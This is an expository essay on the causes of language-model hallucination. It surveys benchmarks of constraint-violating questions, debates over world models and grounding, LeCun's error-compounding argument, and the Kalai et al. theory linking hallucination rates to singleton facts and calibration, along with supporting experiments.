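Another approach is to ask models questions in which the familiar answer cannot work. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, as people usually do for that distance, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

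The group built 500 such questions, each with two options. They started from a large collection of word associations, in which people had written the first words that came to mind when they saw another word. They used GPT to turn these into everyday situations where the tempting option violates some constraint. They then removed bad questions, first with Claude and then with human readers. In one question, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the options are to bring the tractor or walk over without it.

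None of the models could search the web or use other tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 3.6 percent of the questions wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2 percent and the non-reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2 36.4 percent. On 211 of the 500 questions, at least one of the four models failed. By the group's classification, this happened on 59 percent of the questions about tests and diagnoses, such as the one about the tractor, but on only 12 percent of those that involved scanning a label attached to an object.

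Like miscounted letters, these mistakes are consistent with the claim that models can't tell the possible from the impossible, because the recommended action can't achieve its purpose. But each question had only two options, and the wrong one was designed to be tempting, so a model that couldn't apply such constraints at all should have been wrong at least half the time. Three of the four models answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly. The error rates also don't show how often models make these mistakes in ordinary use, because the group deliberately wrote misleading questions.

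Some of the questions have little to do with what is possible. One asks how to tell a projection operator something during a live show. The wrong option, walking over and speaking, is possible but would disturb the performance. In another, the payroll office needs only a copy of a receipt, while a toll agency needs the original. The wrong option there allocates the documents badly but doesn't break a law of nature.

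A model that gives a wrong answer about the tractor may not represent the fact that a mechanic can't watch a belt that isn't there, or it may represent the fact and fail to apply it. We can't tell which from the everyday questions, because the group didn't ask the models about each constraint separately. The group did ask separate questions in a second experiment, but those were about facts rather than physical constraints.

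For that experiment, they wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a short biography that could fit either person, then a fact that rules one of them out. For example, one question describes a theoretical physicist who never received the Nobel Prize in Physics and offers Albert Einstein and Edward Witten as the candidates. In separate conversations, they asked the model whether Einstein had received the prize and whether Witten had.

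Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to do little reasoning, chose the wrong scientist in 23.9 percent of the questions. It answered both of the separate questions correctly for 76 percent of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19 percent of those. These cases made up about three fifths of its errors. The share of errors it made despite knowing both facts is probably somewhat lower, because the separate questions were yes-or-no, and random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. Lucky guesses are still unlikely to explain most of these cases.

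More reasoning often helped the models use the information they had. It cut Claude's error rate to 6.2 percent and DeepSeek's from 37.2 to 10.6 percent. It made little difference to GPT-5.2, whose rate fell from 11.8 to 10.3 percent, and Gemini's rose slightly, from 2.5 to 3.2 percent. Gemini had also helped to write the questions, so its low error rates may overstate its ability. When the questions included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting produced no errors, and the highest error rate was 3.4 percent.

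Hu, Tong and colleagues explain both sets of errors as a competition between two paths to an answer. One path follows the constraint, and the other follows an association that is common in the training text, such as the one between short distances and walking. Each path starts with a weight, π, that reflects how common it is in training. The wording of the question can then raise or lower each weight, by a factor of at most *B*. It follows that

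$$\frac{\text{final weight of the association}}{\text{final weight of the constraint}} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{B^2} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{association}}}{\pi_{\text{constraint}}}.$$

If *B* is 3, an association that starts out more than nine times as heavy as another remains heavier whatever the question contains. The algebra is sound, but it describes a simplified model of inference. The group had no access to the training text, so they could not measure the weights in any of the systems they tested.

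Hu, Tong and colleagues tested one simple version of the idea, that models just favour the more famous scientist, and the results contradicted it. They measured fame by the length of a scientist's Wikipedia page, its number of readers and its external links. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the error rate was 8.2 percent in those cases and 13.5 percent in the others. The researchers suggest that the associations that cause errors are narrower, linking a particular person to an award, a university or a job.

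## World models and contact with the world

Anyone who imagines walking to the car wash can see that the car would still be at home. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, say language models miss such things because they lack a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they can change. Other critics object that a language model's words have no contact with the things they refer to. These are separate complaints, though people often treat them as one, because a system can have either a world model or contact with the world without the other. For example, a chess program keeps an exact model of its board without ever touching a piece, while a security camera is in constant contact with a room but has no model of what could happen there.

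### What the critics mean

In the mid-2025 essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus uses "world model" to mean any lasting, stable, updatable record of some set of things, such as a database of people's addresses. Marcus argues that language models have no such database, so they rebuild each fact from fragments of text, "and that is why they hallucinate". For example, ChatGPT once called the comedian Harry Shearer British, although Wikipedia lists his birthplace as Los Angeles and thousands of other pages cover his life.

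Marcus's main example is chess. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, and then made that move in a game. A computer scientist who played against o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, got it to make illegal moves after four and six moves. Those models are now well over a year old.

LeCun uses the term "world model" more narrowly than Marcus. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes it as something that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action. A system could then plan by searching for actions that lead to a goal state. A list of birthdays would therefore be a world model for Marcus but not for LeCun. According to *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese magazine article (蒋, 2026), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute has complained that the term can now stand for everything current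 AI lacks.

LeCun's latest argument against relying on text compares amounts of data. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported on 30 November that he puts all publicly available text at 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or about 100 terabytes. He calculates that a child takes in about the same amount through the optic nerves in its first four years, at about 2 megabytes a second over some 16,000 waking hours. The figures are rough. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides of a Harvard lecture, LeCun estimated that a child receives 50 times as much data as a language model, partly because he assumed a rate ten times higher for the optic nerve.

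The complaint about lack of contact with the world is older. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more unknown symbols. He called this the symbol grounding problem, where grounding is the link between words and the things they refer to. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the idea to language models in 2020. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. When an islander facing a bear asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give a useful reply because it has never encountered the things the words refer to. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

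### Boards, streets and orbits

Experimenters can test whether a model trained only on sequences can build a world model, as long as they choose a world small enough to describe completely. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) chose Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight grid and flip any opposing discs they enclose. They trained a GPT model only on lists of moves, using 60 tokens, one for each square a player can move to. They didn't give it the rules or tell it that there was a board.

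The researchers then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's internal numbers, and the probes largely succeeded. When the researchers changed those numbers to encode a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match, so the model was using the representation. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that a simpler probe also works if it is trained to distinguish "my disc" from "your disc", labels that swap at every turn, instead of black from white. Marcus grants that the Othello result is solid, but says it is the only such result he knows of.

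Vafa, Chen and colleagues argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that the usual tests for world models are too easy. One such test measures how often a model's next move in a game is legal. Suppose a game consists of dropping discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000 discs, until all are full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

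They proposed two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same situation, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different situations, the model should allow at least one continuation after one sequence that it rules out after the other. To try the tests, they turned taxi journeys in Manhattan into sequences, each with a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on three kinds of route: the shortest, the shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and random wandering.

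All three models did very well on the easy tests. Their next turn was legal almost every time, and a probe could read the current intersection from their internal numbers in more than 90 percent of cases. The stricter tests, shown in the table, gave a different result. The "same place" column scores how well a model allowed the same continuations after two routes to one spot. The "different places" column gives the share of continuations legal from only one of two places that the model correctly identified as such. The last two columns show how many complete routes were valid, first normally and then when the researchers gave each turn a 10 percent chance of being replaced by a random legal one.

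| Training routes | Same place | Different places | Valid routes | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% |
| Random wandering | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the wandering model's routes, and it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. To check whether a few slips could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan than the model's map was.

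An incoherent map therefore did little harm until something unusual happened. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path 97 percent of the time between pairs of points it had not seen in training. This counts against a simple version of Marcus's argument, since a system with a poor world model can still be right almost all the time in familiar conditions. It supports a more careful version, in which errors appear when conditions change.

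Training data made a large difference, and its variety probably mattered more than its quantity. The successful wandering model was trained on 91 million routes and the shortest-route model on only 2.9 million. But the model trained on altered lengths had 31 million routes and the same 1.5 billion parameters as the wandering model, and it handled detours no better than the smallest model. Shortest routes contain no examples of a driver recovering from a wrong turn.

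The same tests gave different results for two Othello models. A model trained on synthetic games, made of random legal moves, passed both tests. A model trained on championship games failed to group most of the openings that lead to the same board, and it broke down as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves on it. The amount of training data is harder to rule out as an explanation here. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), a later study of the question, used 23.8 million synthetic games and 132,588 championship games.

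These were all small models trained on a single kind of sequence. Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general-purpose language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave complete information. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored 21 percent on the "same place" test. The best model scored 53 percent.

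In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether good prediction leads to discovering the law behind it, a question closer to Chomsky's. Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Newton's theory of forces explained those shapes and also applied to many other problems. The researchers simulated planets orbiting suns, turned the planets' positions into sequences and trained a transformer to predict what came next. Its predictions were accurate, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

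They then trained it further on a small set of examples giving the gravitational force on a planet at points along its path. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should have needed few examples to predict the remaining forces correctly. Instead, the model predicted forces that followed a nonsensical law, and the law changed with the sample when they repeated the exercise on other samples of solar systems.

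The general idea is to see how a model extends a small amount of new information. In Othello, the researchers gave every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the model on a few labelled games and looked at the labels it gave to others. If it represents the board, two games that reach the same board should get the same label. The score is

$$P\big(\hat{m}(x) = \hat{m}(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big),$$

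where *m̂*(*x*) is the label the model gives to game *x* and *φ*(*x*) is the board that the game leads to. A matching score checks that games with different boards often get different labels, since a model that labelled everything 0 would otherwise do perfectly. The models tended to group games by which moves were legal next, even where the boards differed. They had learned what next-move prediction required and not much beyond it.

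The orbit experiment is good evidence for the essay's claim that prediction can succeed without explanation. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, which are trained on many physics texts that state Newton's law and do not have to discover it from coordinates. A model that fails to find Newton's law can still have some world model, since Kepler's ellipses rule out most conceivable paths through the sky.

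### Errors that compound

LeCun has also argued that hallucination follows from writing one token at a time. His 2024 slides declare such models "doomed" and give the reason in a line. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - e)^n.$$

With a 1 percent error rate per token, a 100-token answer would be correct only 37 percent of the time. LeCun adds that this is "not fixable" without a major redesign.

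Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the algebra is right but assumes that the error rate is the same at every token, that errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from an error. LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. He also stated the assumption next to the formula in his September 2025 slides, as PPC Land reported in *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

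A constant error rate is the easiest assumption to challenge. Let *e*ₜ be the chance that token *t* puts a correct answer out of reach, given that one was still within reach before it. The exact probability of a correct answer is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n),$$

and this holds whether or not errors are independent. It shrinks towards zero with length only if the risks keep adding up. In "Adam Kalai's birthday is 3 July", nearly all the risk lies in the date. Adding 50 safe words would hardly change the chance that the answer is right. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes a similar case that a small number of key tokens carry most of the load, citing a finding that only about 9 percent of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. That figure measures dependence, however, and not how often each token is wrong.

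A model's ability to recover from errors matters just as much. A model that works through a problem in writing can reach a wrong result, check it and replace it, so the chance that its answer is wrong may rise and then fall, as *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* argues. Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a process that can go off track and return. If the chance of going off track is *e* at each step and the chance of getting back is *r*, the share of time on track settles at *r*/(*e* + *r*). With *e* at 1 percent and *r* at 10 percent, that is 91 percent however long the answer gets, whereas LeCun's formula gives 0.004 percent after 1,000 tokens. Algebra alone can't determine which curve is right. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a theoretical treatment of how reliability decays with length, assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier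 error.

The taxi detours test that assumption on a small scale. Each detour pushed the model off its intended route but left a legal way to the destination. The two models trained on shortest routes seldom found it, and the wandering model nearly always did, although all three wrote one direction at a time. The two that usually failed had seen no corrections in their training. Researchers who train machines to imitate human experts know this problem well. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that slowly drifts off the road.

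Progress in mathematics also counts against the formula. In 2024 LeCun's slides listed mathematics among the things language models are not good for. By October 2026 he was telling an audience in Seoul that they excel at mathematics and programming, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said this was because such sequences are predictable. But proofs and programs are often long, and a single wrong step can ruin them, so uncorrectable errors should do the most damage there.

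Even if the formula were exact, it would not explain hallucinations in short answers, because it implies that short answers are the safest. At an error rate of 1 percent per token, a five-token answer would be right 95 percent of the time. Yet DeepSeek-V3 was wrong all three times it was asked for Kalai's birthday, although the answer was only a day and a month.

### Reference through other people's words

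The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reply to the grounding objection in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and treat reference, the link between a representation and a thing in the world, as central. In their view, a language model can have that link without eyes or hands, because reference can come from a causal history. People can talk about Aristotle today because each generation learned the name from an earlier one, back to those who knew him. Similarly, people saw peonies and wrote about them, and that writing shaped a model's internal numbers.

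They argue that training on human feedback strengthens the link because people then reward answers for fitting the world, not just for resembling text. They also allow that some models achieve reference in limited domains without such feedback. They leave open whether any of these systems understands language, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions the value of reference if it is not evidence of understanding.

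Reference has some bearing on hallucination, because a sentence has to be about Kalai before it can be false about him. If DeepSeek-V3's dates referred to nothing, they would be noise that readers mistook for statements. A defender of Bender and Koller can answer that readers supply the reference, and this may well be right. But the date is wrong on both views, and neither explains why the model produced 3 July when it could have said that it didn't know. Contact with a person doesn't prevent such errors either, since many people would get a close colleague's birthday wrong.

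### Which false answers a world model would prevent

A model of the kind LeCun describes would catch errors about the results of actions, such as advice to chill a drink with fire or to walk to the car wash. A model of the chessboard would rule out a queen jumping over a knight. In each case, the system would also have to check the prediction before answering. ChatGPT broke the rule about queens even though it could state it, and the modal difference vectors described earlier show that a distinction can exist inside a model without controlling its output.

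A better model of physics would not have prevented the error about Shearer's nationality, because no law of nature stops an American comedian from having been born in London. A stable record of the kind Marcus describes would have helped, since the fact was available in thousands of places and ChatGPT failed to retain it. Marcus also cites a summer reading list in the *Chicago Sun-Times* that credited real authors with invented books. Those books could have existed, but a nearly complete library catalogue can expose them as inventions, because a book missing from it very probably doesn't exist.

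Birthdays lack that advantage, because if Kalai's date of birth is missing from a database, nobody can infer the date from the gap. LeCun's kind of model couldn't supply it either, since it predicts what follows from a given state of the world, and the date of a past birth would have to be part of the input. More sensory data wouldn't help, since the four-year-old in LeCun's comparison has taken in 100 terabytes of visual data and still can't work out from it when Kalai was born.

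When a database lacks a fact, it can return an empty field. A system that told the user the field was empty would give a valid response without any more information about Kalai. In this sense, Marcus is right that access to a reliable record would have prevented the error, but the benefit comes from recognizing that the information is missing, and a language model connected to the same database could still guess the missing fact.

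Kalai and colleagues describe hallucinations as classification errors that arise when a system cannot distinguish incorrect statements from facts. In those terms, a better world model removes the errors that its rules or records can expose, but it still leaves the language model with 365 possible dates for Kalai's birthday.

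## Why training on text cannot settle facts that have no pattern

A model can predict text well without any record of which of 365 possible dates is Adam Kalai's birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove that predicting text well itself leads a base model to state falsehoods about facts like this, which follow no pattern, even if every sentence in its training text is true. One can roughly estimate how often from the training text. The proof compares writing a text with judging whether a given text is valid. It shows that the share of the model's writing that is wrong is at least about twice the share of texts that its probabilities misjudge.

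### Judging texts and writing them

In their theory, Kalai and colleagues divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, *V*, and errors, *E*. In their invented examples, "There are 2 D's in LADDER" and "I don't know Zdan's birthday" are valid, "Greatings. How kan eye help?" is a spelling error, and "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" is a factual error. For hallucination, they define *E* as the plausible texts that contain at least one falsehood.

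The is-it-valid task is to label texts as valid or not. Half of the texts come from the training source, which by assumption produces only valid ones. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Someone who flips a coin for every text will get half of them wrong on average, and so will someone who labels every text invalid.

A language model can do this task without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every text. Kalai and colleagues turn it into a judge with a single rule: accept a text if the model's probability for it is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and reject it otherwise. They then prove that

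$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err with the subscript "iiv" is the share of texts it mislabels when acting as a judge. The fraction |*V*|/|*E*| is small when falsehoods greatly outnumber truths. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model writes texts that the rule accepts and how often its training source produces those same texts.

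The proof splits the texts at the threshold, a probability of 1/|*E*|. Each false text that the judge accepts adds 1/(2|*E*|) to the judge's error rate, because false texts make up half the test and are all equally likely to appear in it. But the judge accepts a text only if the model writes it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, so each of these false texts adds more than twice as much to the model's probability of writing something false.

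Below the threshold, the judge's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. Let *p*(*B*) be the probability that the training source produces a rejected text. Such texts make up *p*(*B*)/2 of the test, and the judge gets all of them wrong. The model writes rejected texts with a probability of at least *p*(*B*) − δ. At most |*V*| of these texts are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so valid texts account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that probability. The rest, at least *p*(*B*) − δ − |*V*|/|*E*|, is the probability of errors. Adding the parts above and below the threshold gives the theorem, and no step depends on how the model works inside.

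### One birthday that the training text omits

The theory treats the training text as a finite sample from a larger source. Suppose someone's birthday is in the source but not in the sample, and the model has to answer with a date. One of the 365 dates is valid, so |*V*| is 1 and |*E*| is 364. As before, a model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 is wrong 364 times out of 365.

As a judge, the same model accepts only dates with a probability above 1/364. Since 1/365 is slightly lower, it rejects them all. It is right about every false date and wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so its error rate is 1/2. It accepts no texts, so neither the model nor the source can produce an accepted one, and δ is 0. The theorem then gives

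$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{364} - 0 = \tfrac{363}{364}.$$

The guaranteed error rate is 99.7253 percent and the actual one 99.7260 percent, so in this case the theorem gives away almost nothing.

Suppose the model puts all its probability on 3 July, and that date is wrong. The judge accepts 3 July, the model always outputs it and the source never does, so δ is 1 and the guaranteed error rate falls to 0, even though the model is wrong every time. A model can therefore still make errors when a large δ removes the guarantee that it will.

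A model that always answers "I don't know" avoids these errors. But δ is again 1, because the source gives a date and the model doesn't. So a model can avoid errors about missing facts only by departing from the text it learned to predict.

### Why pretraining favours a guess

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. To see why, imagine multiplying the probabilities of all accepted texts by a factor *s* and then rescaling everything so that the total is 1 again. If *L* is the average pretraining penalty, a short calculation shows that

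$$\delta = \left|\frac{dL}{ds}\right| \quad \text{at } s = 1.$$

So whenever δ is not zero, a small adjustment of this kind would lower the penalty. If the model is flexible enough to make that adjustment, δ should be close to zero once training reaches a point where no small adjustment lowers the penalty.

This is a weak form of calibration, because a model that knew nothing and gave every text the same probability would also have a δ of zero. The evidence that real base models are calibrated is also somewhat indirect. Kalai and Vempala (2023) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which the theory builds on, that the good calibration results for GPT-4's base model come from a multiple-choice test, while the theory is about free-form text.

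Training on text pushes a model to guess, as the penalty for a single date shows. Suppose an obituary gives a birthday that the model has never encountered. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates incurs a penalty of about 5.9. One that puts 99 percent on "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over the dates incurs about 10.5. The cautious model predicts obituaries worse because they don't usually say that the birthday is unknown.

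Kalai and Vempala make the same point with a sentence saying that a woman named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well. A program that composes whole sentences from the same probabilities will describe meals that never happened. They would expect even a superintelligent system to do this if its goal were to predict text accurately, because they attribute the invention to that goal and not to a lack of intelligence.

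Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text would not solve the problem either. The theorem already counts them as valid and holds even if the source contains many. A calibrated model would learn to output "I don't know" about as often as it appears in the source for a given question. But people write it when they don't know the answer, whether or not the answer is in the model's training text.

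### Estimating what the training text leaves out

The birthday example assumes that a fact is missing from the training data. To turn the theory into a rate, Kalai and colleagues need to know how often facts are missing, so they use an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Under this estimate, the probability that the next item drawn will be one the sample does not contain equals the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once.

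Suppose a training set has ten statements of birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two are about two people who each appear once. The singleton rate is 2 in 10, so about a fifth of further statements from the same source should be about someone new. We can check this by removing each statement in turn and looking for the same person in the other nine. Only the two singletons have no match, so two of the ten statements would have been about someone new to a reader of the other nine.

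Kalai and colleagues apply this to questions whose answers are arbitrary. In their model, chance picks the correct answer to each question, and no answer gives any information about another. With *N* training examples and a singleton rate sr, which leaves out examples that abstain, any training method has at least a 99 percent chance of producing a model for which

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

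where |*E*| is now the number of wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ).

Kalai and colleagues show in the paper's supplement how missing facts lead to errors. Training cannot depend on answers that the training text lacks, so the mathematics is the same if chance picks those answers after training, when the model has already accepted or rejected every possible date. Accepting a date is very likely to be a mistake, but it adds little to the error rate because each false date is only a tiny part of the test. The model seldom errs by rejecting a date, but rejecting the true one adds far more because that date makes up half the test. The two effects balance exactly, so on average the model is wrong half the time about missing facts, whatever it accepts. Doubling that gives an error rate about equal to the share of facts that are missing.

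The table applies the formula to birthdays with a singleton rate of 20 percent and δ at 0. The last column gives a matching upper bound. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method whose error rate stays below this figure, again with 99 percent probability.

| Training examples | Any calibrated model errs at least | One calibrated method errs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | no guarantee | 24% |
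| 1 million | 8% | 21% |
| 10 million | 15% | 20% |
| 1 billion | 19% | 20% |

With a billion examples the two figures are nearly equal, so in this setting the singleton rate is very close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach. The method in the last column memorizes every answer in the training text, including the singletons. For the other questions, it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks a date at random. Its errors are therefore all about people whose birthdays are missing from the training text, and the singletons are only a measure of how many such people there are.

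The 20 percent is hypothetical. Kalai and colleagues do not measure the singleton rate of any real training set, but they point out that it should vary greatly with the kind of fact. Country capitals appear repeatedly, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the formula does not imply that models must get any wrong. This is consistent with how rarely models make errors about capitals. Many birthdays appear in only one obituary, and the minutes of a town meeting may contain dozens of details that no one repeats.

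A larger training set would not necessarily lower the rate. Kalai and Vempala note that in many large collections, the share of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from training text, which can leave a fact that appeared on two copies of a page appearing only once.

The 2023 version of the theory assumed that a model produces statements, each containing at most one arbitrary fact, with no questions to answer and no option to abstain. It reached a similar formula. If half of all posts about people's lunches report something that appears only once, a calibrated model's reports about lunches should be false about half the time. The result holds separately for each type of fact, so a model that is unreliable about lunches could still be reliable about something else.

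### Errors where there is a pattern to learn

Kalai and colleagues attribute errors such as DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the Ds in DEEPSEEK to a poor model, meaning one that cannot represent the relevant pattern or has not fitted it well. The singleton rate cannot explain this miscount because the answer follows from the spelling. A system that has learned to count letters can work it out for a word it has never seen.

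The is-it-valid theorem covers this case too. Take all the judges that one could make from a given design by varying its internal numbers and its threshold, and let opt be the lowest error rate that any of them achieves. If even the best judge is often wrong, then every model of that design will often write errors, because

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{opt} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Their clearest example is the trigram model, a common design in the 1980s and 1990s that predicted each word from the previous two. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". In both cases its only input is "out of". If it outputs "her mind" with probability *q*, it is wrong with probability 1 − *q* in the first sentence and *q* in the second, so its average error rate is one half. No amount of training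 text changes that, although the rule is obvious to anyone who reads the whole sentence.

When counting letters, V3 read words as tokens rather than individual letters, and R1 got around this by spelling out the word. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, then V3 did not fail for lack of information. They add that questions about letters may also be rare in training text, but think this matters less because R1 counted correctly.

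Invented references are harder to explain. Even an article that nobody cites usually appears on its author's web page, in a curriculum vitae and in several indexes, so the singleton rate for titles should be low. But made-up articles and legal cases are among the best-known hallucinations, and lawyers have paid a $5,000 fine for submitting invented cases to a court. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity is a cause, because a model's parameters have to store much more than titles. A database of titles compiled from the same training text would be more reliable. This explanation is plausible, but it was not derived from the theorem, which shows only that missing facts do not force these errors.

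A model can give false answers even when no fact is missing and its design is sound. A base model may repeat conspiracy theories and misconceptions from its training text. The theory leaves out this problem because it assumes that the text has no errors. Unusual questions can also mislead a model. A model asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may instead answer the more common question about feathers and lead, and so get it wrong.

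### Experiments with controlled repetition

Testing the singleton formula on a commercial model would require its training text, which developers rarely release. Miao and Kearns (2025) therefore built their own training sets for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* and controlled how often each fact appeared. *PNAS* published the study in February 2026 and lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, initials and affiliations that match Kalai and Vempala.

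Their simplest experiments used film records from IMDb, each with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated records according to a Pareto distribution, in which a few records appear many times and most appear rarely, and varied its shape to get different singleton rates. They drew 10,000 records from each distribution to train a bigram model, which predicts each entry from the one before. The model then generated 10,000 records, and any record outside the true set counted as a hallucination.

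As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50 percent. The theory would put the hallucination rate near 100 percent for a calibrated model that had seen every fact once, but these models became less calibrated as the singleton rate rose, which lowers the minimum hallucination rate that the theory guarantees. Miao and Kearns found that the relationship varied a good deal between types of model, and they advise against reading the formula as an equation.

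Part of the rise may also come from the bigram design. A bigram model chooses a film's year based only on the genre, so it can easily join the halves of two true records into a false one. Miao and Kearns report that models that use more of the preceding text hallucinate less but show the same relationship.

They also tested small transformers, using two sizes of T5, which has separate parts for processing input and generating output, and two sizes of GPT-2, which has a single part for both. They trained these further on 10,000 synthetic biographies, varying the singleton rate from 15.5 to 99.8 percent. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. Models trained on sets with fewer singletons learned faster and hallucinated less.

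If calibration forces a model to guess, damaging it in the right way might reduce hallucination. Miao and Kearns tested this while keeping the singleton rate at about 28 percent. They trained the smaller T5 normally for two thirds of the run, then repeated 5 percent of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose and the hallucination rate fell by about 40 percent. The model became overconfident about the repeated biographies, so it produced those more often and less often attempted facts it had barely learned.

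They measured accuracy separately, by giving the model the start of a fact and checking whether its most probable completion was right. Accuracy stayed about the same after the change, while in the normal run it kept improving slowly.

The GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, did not show the 40 percent reduction. Repeating examples late in training increased hallucination in these models, while repeating them at the beginning reduced it by 8 to 10 percent. Doing both had no benefit in any model. Miao and Kearns suggest that the two designs learn from repetition differently, but they did not test that explanation. They also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts when nobody asked for them. The experiments support the theory's general claim that singletons, calibration and hallucination are connected, but they do not yet offer a dependable way to reduce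 hallucination in large models.

### Assumptions and objections

Several of the theory's simplifications make its estimates too low, if anything, because real training text contains falsehoods, people ask questions unlike those in the training data, and wrong answers can usually be phrased in many ways. But the assumption that facts are arbitrary can make the estimates too high. Kalai and Vempala mention people who eat the same lunch at the same place every day, whose meals a model could predict without having seen them reported. The more pattern there is in a set of facts, the less closely the singleton rate is related to errors about them.

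Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the 2023 version defines truth only by the source, so a statement is a fact if the source could produce it and a hallucination otherwise. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that could never appear there would be a hallucination. They also note that the guarantee disappears for a large enough training set if one assumes only that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala avoided this by also assuming that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to occur in the source.

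Das and Srivastava drop the additional assumption. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training text. Suppose that at most one in a thousand unseen statements is true and that the model has no way to tell which. Their theorem then gives a 99 percent chance that at least 90 percent of the innovation rate comes from false statements. This holds whether the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of which are false, or concentrates it on one, which is almost certainly false.

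The theorem holds whether or not the model is calibrated, which agrees with the example of the model that put everything on 3 July. Giving up calibration does not help a model that goes on stating unseen facts, although the 2023 title could suggest otherwise. But the theorem depends heavily on the premise that a model cannot tell which unseen statements are true, which suits birthdays but fails for arithmetic. Models often write new sentences that are true because they follow from something the model has learned, and "17 + 38 = 55" may be one of them.

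Das and Srivastava also trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the share of generated texts that were new closely tracked the share that were hallucinations. But their judges, one human panel and four language models, assessed whether each text could be a review, not whether anything in it was true, so the result is better evidence about gibberish than about false facts.

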